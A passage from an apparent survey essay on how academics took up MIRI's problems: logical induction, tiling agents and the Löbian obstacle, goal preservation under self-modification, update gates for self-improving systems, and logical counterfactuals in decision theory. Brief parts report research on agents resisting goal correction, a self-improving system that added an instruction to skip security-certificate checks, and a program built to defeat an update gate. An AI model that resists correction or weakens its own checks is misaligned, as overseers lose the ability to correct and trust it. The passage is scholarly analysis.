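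Other researchers mention logical induction but work on something else. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops estimates based on arguments about a particular quantity, whereas a logical inductor relies on whichever methods have predicted well so far. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) recommends logical induction to mathematicians as one way for a program to judge what another program will do before finding a proof. But the open problem he poses in that part of the survey is about the length of proofs that use Löb's theorem.

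Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, address nearly the same question as MIRI but do not cite MIRI's answer. They prove that no computable function can assign a probability to every sentence of arithmetic while giving all theorems probability 1 and correctly adding the probabilities of incompatible sentences. The closest alternative is a function that a computer can approach through a series of guesses, with no way to tell how close each guess is. They consider such a function useless to finite beings and are unsure how to define a computable function that learns logically.

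A logical inductor is a candidate. Its prices can be computed every day because they can break the laws of probability on any given day and obey them only in the limit. The objection about not knowing how close the guesses are also applies to logical inductors, but a paper on this subject written ten years after they were introduced could be expected to discuss them.

Logical uncertainty therefore barely counts as adopted, because newcomers have published so little refereed work on it. Much of the other follow-up is on internet forums. GreaterWrong's *logical induction* page, which collects forum posts on the topic, includes one by Demski from November 2025. ECCC's *Reports tagged with logical uncertainty* lists only the 2016 paper. ECCC is a major server for complexity theory reports, but this is weak evidence because related reports may use other keywords.

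Bounded rationality counts as an adopted problem largely because computer science departments mostly continued their own older work on it. *Will AI Trade?* (2025), for example, defines a player's rationality as its computing power and allows only strategies that a machine with finite memory could carry out. Logical induction probably attracted fewer computer scientists because the study of algorithms is largely about how many steps a task takes, and logical induction gives them almost nothing to measure or improve.

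## Published work on self-modification and trust in successors

An agent that designs a smarter successor can't calculate everything the successor will do, so it has to estimate, as a reasoner does when it runs out of time. As Demski and Garrabrant describe it, the first agent has all the power because it decides what to build, but the successor also does because it is far more intelligent. The first agent therefore needs some general reason to trust the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized the problem in a 2013 MIRI draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs could approve a successor that follows the same rule, which would approve another, and so on indefinitely.

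### Why a program turns down its own copy

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) uses a toy case in which a program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose source code it can read, as its successor. The designer wants it to accept the chocolate and a wide range of successors, as long as every later program in the line accepts chocolate too. A program is "good" if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors.

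A natural design accepts the chocolate and any successor it can prove to be good. If its proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, then every successor it accepts is good, and so is the program itself. The design runs into trouble when it must decide whether to accept an exact copy of itself.

1. To accept the copy, the program must prove that the copy is good.
2. The copy will accept any program Y that the system proves to be good. So the program must prove, for every Y, "if the system proves that Y is good, then Y is good".
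3. One possible Y refuses chocolate. The system can easily prove that this Y is not good.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if X has a proof, then X is true" also proves X. Let X be "the program that refuses chocolate is good". The system would then prove X.
5. It would have proved both X and its opposite, so it would be inconsistent.

A consistent program of this kind therefore rejects its own copy. People can see that the copy is good, but only because they assume the proof system is sound. The program can't make that assumption, a limitation known as the Löbian obstacle.

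Löb's theorem also lets two FairBots cooperate. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) proves the theorem in twelve lines of symbols. The proof relies on a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then X is true". Any system that includes ordinary arithmetic can express such a sentence by giving every sentence a number.

- Assume that the system proves "if X has a proof, then X is true".
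- Suppose that L has a proof. The system then also proves "if L has a proof, then X is true", which is equivalent to L. It can confirm that L has a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together these give a proof of X.
- So if L has a proof, X has one too, and by the assumption X is then true.
- The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L has a proof, then X is true". That amounts to proving L.
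- L now has a proof, and X follows.

### What the obstacle stops a machine from doing

The mathematician Nik Weaver attended a MIRI workshop on the subject in December 2013 and wrote a reply the same month. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine that may take some action once it has proved a sentence A. He gives four cases, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, where the machine ought to be able to act but can't:

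- It builds an assistant that uses the same proof system, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine learns only that A is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows how the check will turn out.
- It has a short argument that a proof of A exists, but the proof itself is too long for anyone to write out.
- The action requires a statement to hold for every number *n*. The machine knows that it can prove each case separately, but it can't prove the general statement.
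- It proves "either A is true or A is provable", and can't conclude A.

The designers can handle the cases of the assistant and the very long proof with a simple change to the machine's rules, which lets a proof that A is provable count as permission, just like a proof of A. This doesn't help with the other two cases.

The case about all numbers is especially hard to resolve. Let the statement about *n* be "*n* does not encode a proof that 0 = 1". The system can prove that every such statement is provable, because either *n* doesn't encode such a proof and a finite check confirms this, or it does and the system is inconsistent and proves everything. If the system could then infer that no number encodes a proof that 0 = 1, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says no consistent system of this kind can do.

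### Partial ways round

One way around the problem is to give each successor a weaker proof system than its builder. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that T₀ is sound, let T₂ be T₁ plus the assumption that T₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can prove what it needs to know about a successor that uses T₄. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because no system has to prove its own soundness. But the fifth successor uses T₀ and can't approve another. Starting from a stronger system only makes the chain longer, and each generation can prove less than the one before, which conflicts with the goal of self-improvement.

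Parametric polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe, lets every generation use the same system. Roughly, the system contains a number κ whose value its axioms never fix. An agent tries to prove only that its actions are safe for the next κ steps, not that they are safe forever. If a successor proves that its own actions are safe for κ steps, the axioms let the agent conclude that they are safe for κ − 1. The agent's own step brings the total back to κ, so the agent can approve the successor, and the successor can approve the next one for the same reason.

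A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that the chain doesn't have to stop when κ runs out, because no agent in the chain ever learns anything about κ. The drawback is that the trust never covers any definite number of steps, such as a thousand. Someone outside the system can see that the proofs work for any value of κ, but the agent can't.

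Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar, then at the University of Cambridge, turned these ideas into working software. They presented *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* in 2015 at ITP, a refereed conference on proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs. Outside specialists reviewed the paper for a funder in 2016. Working in the proof assistant HOL4, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a certain very large infinite set exists. This let them build a model of HOL4's logic inside that same logic and obtain the principle "if a statement has a proof, then it is true". The result doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the extra assumption makes the system that proves the principle stronger than the system the principle applies to. With infinitely many such assumptions, they extended the method to "model polymorphism", a relative of parametric polymorphism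 meant for verifying systems that replace themselves.

Weaver's own solution replaces truth with a weaker notion, "assertibility", which a sentence has if there is a perfect rational justification for it. In his system, every true sentence is assertible, but nobody may infer that a sentence is true because it is assertible. For sentences about assertibility, he also drops the law that every sentence is either true or false. The system then proves that all its theorems are assertible, and so is its consistency. If the machine may act whenever A is assertible, it can act in all four of his cases. For instance, "either A is true or A is provable" is now enough, because A is assertible either way.

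Weaver also proves, reasoning outside the system, that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetic statement to be assertible. But the machine itself never infers "this is safe" from "it is assertible that this is safe".

Payor's fix is simpler and changes only the definition of "good". A program counts as good if it accepts chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the same sense. To approve its copy, the program has to show that any successor the copy accepts is provably good, which is trivial because the copy accepts only successors it can prove good. The program also accepts the original design that couldn't accept itself. It still rejects a harmless variant that searches for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because approving it would again require trust in the proof system. Payor calls the fix brittle and says somebody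 proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

A more radical response is to stop requiring proofs. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) suggests estimating and minimizing the probability that a system will fail, since proving ethical properties of AI is so hard. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The same year, Paul Christiano and three co-authors described a way to assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities without contradiction, though no real computer could carry it out.

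MIRI researchers later developed reflective oracles, which let an agent have hypotheses about agents like itself. But Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, objects that the oracles do this by letting a computation look ahead to the output of any other, which the builder of a smarter successor can't do. A logical inductor doesn't need to look ahead like this and comes to trust its own later probabilities, but only in the long run.

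### Who took up the obstacle

Very few university researchers published work on self-modification and trust in successors, and most of those who did had some connection with MIRI. Kumar wrote his paper with a MIRI researcher. Weaver had a grant from the US National Science Foundation, but he wrote his paper after MIRI's workshop. Hibbard listed both the University of Wisconsin and MIRI as his affiliations.

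Ahrenbach's preprint is the clearest continuation by someone who didn't help pose the problem. He shows that the obstacle also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists use to model rational agents. The most common logic of knowledge has these rules, among others:

- If an agent knows something, it is true.
- If an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.

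If the agent can also consider sentences about its own knowledge, the proof of Löb's theorem works with "knows" in place of "proves". Since the agent knows that whatever it knows is true, it then knows every statement, including the false ones. The standard logic of belief allows false beliefs but rules out believing a contradiction. Ahrenbach proves that a self-referring agent in that logic does believe one.

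Defenders of these logics could avoid the obstacle by banning self-referential sentences, but game theorists rely on such sentences to define common knowledge, roughly as "this is true, and everybody knows this whole sentence". Ahrenbach instead proposes two weaker logics. He also considers dropping the rule that knowledge must be true, but leaves that for later work because it would go against the whole history of Western philosophy. His argument gives logicians a reason to care about the obstacle even if they have no interest in AI successors, though it hasn't yet produced a visible line of research.

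The contrast with the internet forums is striking. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists 259 comments on Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement alone.

### Why a causal decision theorist would rewrite itself

Even an agent that trusts its successor's reasoning may not want the successor to decide as it does. Suppose a causal decision theorist learns on Monday that the predictor in Newcomb's problem will examine its code on Tuesday and then fill the boxes, and that it will choose on Wednesday. If it leaves its code alone, it will take both boxes and can expect $11,000, given the same 99% accuracy as before. If it rewrites itself on Monday to take only the closed box, it can expect $990,000. The rewrite causes the predictor to put the million in the box, so causal reasoning recommends it. Causal decision theory is therefore not reflectively stable. The agent doesn't become an evidential theorist, though.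 If the predictor had examined its code on Sunday, a rewrite on Monday wouldn't affect what goes in the boxes, and the agent would still plan to take both.

Evidential decision theory has a similar weakness. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates it with counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After the coin lands heads, paying only loses $10, so agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse. Either agent would do better to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay.

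Updateless decision theory was designed for these cases. It recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in, so an updateless agent pays the $10 and doesn't need to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues think that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends its own replacement. A causal theorist can answer, as in the debate over Newcomb's problem, that some situations reward irrational agents. That may be a good defense of causal decision theory as an account of rationality, but it won't reassure a designer, because a machine that can edit itself wouldn't keep the designer's rule.

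### Tiling theorems for agents that use probabilities

Demski and colleagues also try to prove that updateless agents would choose not to modify themselves. They assume throughout that the world is "fair", which roughly means that payoffs depend on what an agent does and not on how it thinks or what language its code is in. Without an assumption like this, the theorems would be false, because the world could give lower payoffs to agents that don't modify themselves.

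The result is easy for an agent that chooses a complete plan in advance, with a response to everything it might observe. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan produces the same behavior without the rewrite. In a fair world the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues admit that this isn't very satisfying. An agent that has settled everything in advance does no later reasoning that it would need to trust.

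A more realistic agent works out each response when it needs it, but it can then fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and then presses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it believes it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself into one that plans ahead.

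The main theorem rules out such traps by assumption. It then shows that the agent has no strict preference for rewriting itself even if it doesn't know what it will choose later, only the rule by which it will choose. Two of the other assumptions are very strong:

- Each rewrite changes the response to a single observation, and it can't set off further rewrites.
- The agent knows how good its best later choice will be before it knows which choice that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you've found it.

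The assumption about later choices removes much of the problem the theorem was meant to address, which was how to trust a successor without foreseeing its decisions. Demski and colleagues come close to saying this, and they present their proofs as sketches. An unsigned document, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes the assumption slightly by showing that an agent whose estimate is off by a small amount can gain at most that amount by rewriting itself. Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) reports a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he considers an incremental improvement. The follow-up paper has no special class of rewrites that always succeed, and any action may disrupt the agent's own computation.

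Very few people do this research. In late 2024, Demski wrote that he knew of no one else from the earlier work on tiling who was still working on it. He had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, partly because he thought probabilistic results could be strong enough and would need tricks that were less suspicious. His two co-authors joined through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program.

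According to the page *Abram Demski* from MATS, a program that trains safety researchers, Demski now puts less effort into perfecting decision theory and wants to model something closer to what happens in leading AI companies. He imagines two logical inductors, one standing for human science and philosophy and the other for AI progress, and asks when one should trust the other.

### Would an agent keep its goals?

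Academics have done more work on goal preservation, because ordinary reinforcement learning models can represent it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent that can rewrite its goal will keep it.

Suppose, for example, that a chess program has ten games left to play and expects to win six of them if it keeps trying to win. It could instead rewrite its goal so that every game counts as a win, but it would then play carelessly and actually win only one. The table shows how many wins three kinds of agent would count for each option.

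| How the agent judges the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then ("hedonistic") | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing that its play would change ("ignorant") | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| By its present goal, foreseeing that its play would change ("realistic") | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt, Filan and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for a "realistic" agent, which judges the future by its current goal and predicts how modifying itself would change its behavior.

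"Harmless" here means that the agent achieves its original goal as well as it would if it couldn't rewrite itself. If the designers chose the wrong goal, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to change it. In the 2019 study of reward tampering, the agent that avoided the user was realistic in this sense. The agent that accepted correction did so because it planned as if its settings would never change, which makes it ignorant. Reflective stability therefore partly conflicts with willingness to accept correction, which may be why MIRI's agenda treats them as separate problems.

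The 2016 result also requires perfect reasoning. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, by Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak (2020), studied four imperfections. An agent may sometimes choose a slightly worse action than the best one, have a goal that differs a little from what people want, have an inaccurate model of the world, or give the wrong weight to the future. If the agent sometimes chooses slightly worse actions, self-modification can make its performance deteriorate exponentially. The harm from the other three imperfections doesn't grow over time.

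Discounting can cause this. Suppose an agent values each step 10% less than the step before, and is careless about losses it currently values at up to 1 point. A loss of 2.9 points ten steps from now counts as only 1 point today, because 2.9 × 0.9¹⁰ is about 1. So does a loss of about 10 points 22 steps from now. The agent may therefore accept a rewrite that leaves a later version of itself doing very badly. An agent that can't rewrite itself makes a fresh choice at every step, so it never falls more than 1 point short as it values outcomes at that step.

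Neither paper depends on Löb's theorem. Their agents calculate expected utilities, perhaps with errors, and don't have to justify their own methods of calculation. This makes the problem easier to study but leaves out the difficulty that had stopped MIRI's proof-based agents.

### Self-improving systems return

By 2026, researchers were building systems that edit their own prompts, code and tools. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026), a survey led from Renmin University of China, compares its coverage with that of seven other 2026 surveys of self-changing systems. Theoretical work on such systems has also increased, but most of it has different starting points from MIRI's.

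Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask whether a system that changes its own way of learning can still learn. All three are at Columbia University, and their paper has been peer reviewed. In their example, a program sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score on the data it has. With a high enough degree, it can fit any finite set of labels, including random ones, so a good fit is no longer evidence that it will classify new points correctly.

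One paper proves that the usual guarantees of learning survive self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models the system could reach by modifying itself. Capacity is, roughly, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. The paper recommends accepting a change only if it improves performance on separate validation data by some margin and keeps the capacity of the new family of models below a cap that depends on the amount of data.

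Wang and colleagues assume that their agent makes a change only when it can formally prove that the change raises its immediate utility. MIRI's proof-based agents are similar, but here the proof concerns only the evidence at hand. It doesn't have to cover changes that the new version will approve later, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. Their review of earlier work doesn't discuss tiling. It starts from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself after proving that the rewrite is useful.

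### No gate accepts exactly the real improvements

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence study gates, which are automatic checks, such as test suites or AI reviewers, that decide whether a proposed update goes ahead. They ask for a gate that always reaches a decision and accepts every real improvement and nothing else.

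Their proof that no such gate exists takes a few lines. Let a program score 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0. Somebody now proposes a replacement that works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on its own code to find out whether the gate will accept it.
2. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts this program, the program is not an improvement, but if the gate rejects it, the program is an improvement. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can contain and use its own code in this way.

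Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of programs that no algorithm can decide. They also show that no search can be guaranteed to find an improvement whenever the proposals include one. A randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time is impossible too, because a deterministic program could compute the gate's exact odds of accepting and decide accordingly. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the program still exists.

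The result depends on letting programs run without a time limit. If the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, and the number of proposals is finite, the gate can run them all and compare their scores. The trick then fails, because a program that has to run the whole gate first can't finish in time.

The guarantee then covers only the score under the time limit. Suppose a program solves all ten tasks in a benchmark, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the program scores 5 and every update has passed the gate, but the program now solves only five tasks. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing again with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

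A gate can also require a proof that each update is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does. If the proof system is sound, the gate never accepts a bad update, but it rejects infinitely many good ones.

### Is an outside gate the old problem?

Moser and colleagues cite MIRI's work on the Löbian obstacle and say they have translated results of this kind into the language of machine learning. That overstates the similarity. Their theorem concerns what any procedure can find out about programs that may run forever, while Löb's theorem concerns whether a proof system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. The Löbian difficulty arises even when the successor is an exact copy. By contrast, an outside gate could approve an exact copy just by comparing the text of the two programs.

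A fixed outside gate is a different problem from tiling, and probably an easier one. As long as the gate stays fixed, it doesn't need to trust itself. The people who installed it need a reason to trust it, but they can use any reasoning they like, including assumptions that the gate's own proof system lacks. They can also make some decisions themselves, and Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human.

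Löb's theorem becomes a problem again if an update can replace the gate. To approve a new gate with the same axioms, a gate that checks proofs would need a proof that whatever those axioms prove is true, which Löb's theorem rules out. The Gödel machine is exposed to this problem because it can rewrite any part of its code, including its proof searcher. A gate that relies on tests avoids the problem, but it can test only a sample of the new gate's decisions, so the new gate may later approve changes that the old one would have rejected.

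Some existing systems can replace the checks on their own updates. Pu and colleagues include changes to the mechanism that governs later updates in their definition of recursive self-improvement, and warn that such changes can make earlier checks invalid. They describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can edit both the agent that does its tasks and its own procedure for improving that agent. The benchmark included tasks with untrusted security certificates, and the system added a standing instruction to skip checking them. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

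## Published work on logical counterfactuals

An agent reasoning about logical counterfactuals treats its code as fixed and asks what would follow from an action that this code rules out. This is stranger than considering whether to rewrite itself, which only requires comparing its present code with different code.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out the value of whichever bill it takes. The agent works as follows:

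1. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*".
2. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five.
3. Otherwise it takes the ten.

If the search is long enough, the agent always finds a reason to take the five, even though it seems that it never could. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0".

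- Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.
- The first half of P is then true, because the five pays $5.
- The second half is true too. In standard logic, an "if–then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
- So if P has a proof, P is true. The proof system can establish this by examining the code.
- By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, and the agent takes the five.

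Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking won't correct the agent, because the proof is valid, and the agent never takes the ten to see what happens.

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. To find the probability of getting $10 if it takes the ten, the agent divides the probability that both happen by the probability that it takes the ten. If it is certain that it won't take the ten, this is 0/0. A little uncertainty isn't enough either. Suppose a robot nearly always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It associates going right with being damaged, so it may keep going left even if the right path is better.

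Designers could instead make the agent try every action now and then, at moments it can't predict. Demski and Garrabrant object that an unpredictable action can have different results from a habitual one. For example, an interviewer hiring a security guard might be able to read an applicant's code. She may overlook a single random theft but would never hire an applicant whose code makes stealing a policy, so an applicant that learned from its random thefts would wrongly conclude that stealing is worthwhile.

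### What functional and updateless decision theory need

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) motivates the problem with cases where standard decision theories do badly. In one, an investing agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. She then sends a demand for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't.

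An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. An agent that pays receives the demand 99.6% of the time, so it loses $100.2 million on average, including the cost of real scandals. An agent that refuses loses $0.6 million on average. A causal decision theorist correctly refuses, but it also defects against an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a rule that holds the scandal fixed when the agent imagines paying, but changes the copy's move when it imagines cooperating.

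In updateless decision theory, an agent settles its policy in advance and treats its choice as the output of an algorithm that may be running in several places. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, presented a close relative, functional decision theory. An agent using this theory asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best result. It cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma against its twin because the twin runs the same function.

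Both theories need logical counterfactuals, because the agent has to imagine its algorithm giving an output that it doesn't give. If the other player runs an exact copy of the algorithm, it is fairly clear what else should change. It is less clear if the other player runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or an algorithm that is merely similar. Levinstein and Soares say that a full version of their theory needs an account of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms, and they leave both for later.

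Soares and Fallenstein tried to make the idea exact in two ways. The first was a graph of logical as well as causal connections, but they didn't know how to draw it for an arbitrary world. The second was a proof search that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and tries every policy for each one. As soon as it finds a proof that choosing a policy leads to the outcome, it adopts that policy.

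This procedure handles the five-and-ten problem. It starts with the $10 outcome and checks whether taking the five provably leads to it. Since the five really pays $5, the conclusion of such a proof could be true only if the agent doesn't take the five. But the agent would take the five as soon as it found the proof, so a sound system can't contain one. The agent then finds the ordinary proof that taking the ten pays $10, and takes the ten.

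The safeguard works only when the procedure evaluates itself. Suppose it evaluates a program that has options worth 3, 2 and 1 and always takes the worst. The system can prove that this program never takes the option worth 2, so "If it takes that option, it gets 3" is true in standard logic, and the procedure may identify that option as the best. The procedure also requires a device that can tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general.

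To go further, Soares and Fallenstein would have had to say which laws of logic fail when a program is assumed to give an output it doesn't actually give, and how this affects other programs. "It is not clear that these questions are meaningful," they wrote, and they were also unsure that a satisfactory method exists, but they were optimistic about making progress. They suggested that if the problem proved too hard, an AI might work out which decision theory people would have wanted, though people would first have to trust it to make that judgment.

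### A sender that shouldn't send

The computer scientists Halpern and Moses ran into a related difficulty long before MIRI did. In *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (2003), they studied programs that act on what they know, including what they know about their own behavior. They presented an early version in 1998 at TARK, the conference where MIRI's researchers later presented logical induction.

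In their example, one computer must send a bit to another over a line that delivers every message after exactly five rounds. A sender that repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgment sends it ten times, while one that stops once it knows the bit has arrived sends it five times. One message would be enough, so a natural rule is "send the bit unless you know the receiver will eventually get it".

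No program can follow the rule that a sender should send a bit unless it knows the bit will arrive. If the sender is about to send the bit, it knows the bit will arrive and so shouldn't send it, but if it is never going to send the bit, it knows the bit won't arrive and so should send it. Halpern, Moses and two co-authors used the rule in a draft of a book and took several months to notice the problem.

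They considered having the sender stop if it knows "if I don't send now, the receiver will still get the bit". This fails in standard logic too, because whenever the sender sends, the "if" part is false, so the whole sentence is true and the rule forbids sending. The same feature of if–then sentences misleads the agent in the five-and-ten problem.

Halpern and Moses solved the problem by having the sender consider, among the situations in which it stays silent, those most like the actual one. They included every way the two computers could behave, even ways that violate the program, and ranked behavior that follows the program as most plausible. The sender then only believes that it will follow its program, so it can consider doing otherwise. After it sends one message, the bit would be delivered even if it then stayed silent, so it sends the bit exactly once.

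The designer has to decide which situations count as most similar, and Halpern and Moses found no guidance on this in the philosophical literature. The choice is fairly easy in their example because a sender that stays silent violates its program but not any law of logic. The example also has no other computer that runs a copy of the sender or tries to predict it, unlike the cases that interested MIRI.

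### Decision theories in causal models

Later academic work has mostly compared the rival decision theories instead of trying to define logical counterfactuals. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) puts these theories into a common notation. A mechanised graph has the usual nodes for variables such as a decision, a prediction and a payoff, and adds a node for the rule that determines each variable. For a decision, this rule is the agent's policy. Unlike causal influence diagrams, these graphs assign probabilities to the agent's own decisions.

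In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's prediction depends on the agent's policy. A causal theorist imagines changing the decision while the policy stays the same. An evidential theorist treats the decision as evidence about the policy, and so about the prediction. A functional theorist imagines changing the policy, which changes the prediction too.

MacDermott and colleagues also consider a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the larger box if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 in the other box after seeing the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that would leave the $1,000 are again far richer on average than agents that would take both boxes. The table shows what each theory recommends.

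| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Functional, but using observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

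The twin case depends on whether changing the agent's policy means changing how the code runs only on the agent's own machine, which leaves the twin alone, or everywhere, which changes the twin too. Functional decision theory uses the second meaning, so it needs a graph of logical dependencies, which MacDermott and colleagues take as given. Researchers can discover ordinary causal links by experiment, for instance by assigning actions at random, but nobody can yet say how an agent would discover logical ones. MacDermott and colleagues call this "an epistemic problem" for the theory.

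They think updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only observed correlations and gives the same answers in all three cases. If so, most researchers could do without logical counterfactuals. But an agent that has already proved which policy it will follow gets 0/0 when it evaluates any other policy, so the substitute doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem.

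Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats the agent's decision theory as a variable that something like education could change, and asks which theory a policymaker should promote. In Newcomb's problem, converting evidential theorists into causal ones gains each of them $1,000, because they now take both boxes, but it may also make the predictor more likely to leave the $1,000,000 box empty. The conversion raises their expected winnings only if that probability rises by less than 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor looks only at things like age, which a person's decision theory doesn't affect, causal decision theory does better. If the predictor can detect how people reason, evidential decision theory usually does better.

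Every premise in this model is possible, because people can change how they decide. But the model applies to a policymaker's question, not to the question facing an agent with fixed code. Sjölander also assumes that agents act independently, which excludes the twins.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, August 2026) defends causal decision theory. Neal argues that people should take both boxes when facing the kind of predictor that could exist today, whose accuracy is good but imperfect. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, and in that case he recommends taking one box on causal grounds, much as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer had argued. The choosers in Neal's standard problem are humans, who can't prove what they will do by reading their own code.

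*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) is a rare example of university work that adopts functional decision theory. Topper, at the University of Central Florida, ran a simulation in which agents using the theory competed with other agents. The difficulty, as he describes it, is that an agent whose decision function gives *b* has to work out what would follow if it gave *c*. He hopes the answer can be derived but doesn't provide a general method.

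### Philosophers on impossible premises

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (Kocurek, 2024) applies their work on these conditionals to functional decision theory. Kocurek argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles. A person facing Newcomb's problem can ask what would happen if her way of deciding, whatever it is, recommended taking one box. This premise is possible because she could have had a different way of deciding. It becomes impossible only if she is certain which function describes her decisions and holds that function fixed. People are rarely in that position, but an AI that can read its own source code might be.

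Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable for such agents, though he leaves open which solution is best. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones and ask which are most similar to ours. Others extend causal models to mathematical facts. Kocurek prefers to treat an impossible premise as a change in what the words mean. On this view, someone who wonders what a cash register would charge if seven eights were 54 is considering a way of using the symbols that makes "seven eights are 54" true.

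The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected that impossible premises could break the laws of probability. If an agent supposes that a sentence and its negation are both true, each seems to get probability 1, but the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek answers that the agent's "not" may differ from the "not" the theorist uses to state those laws. The agent can then accept "A and not A" in its own language without the theorist having to assign inconsistent probabilities.

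Kocurek concedes that a huge number of reinterpretations are possible, and that context determines which are reasonable. An agent would still need to know which ones to use. He suggests that AI systems might learn from experience which ones lead to good choices, but he would prefer an explanation of why those are the right ones.

Other philosophers stay closer to causal decision theory. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment judges an option by the possible worlds in which the agent takes it and everything the decision doesn't causally affect matches the actual world.

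### Should something else replace logical counterfactuals?

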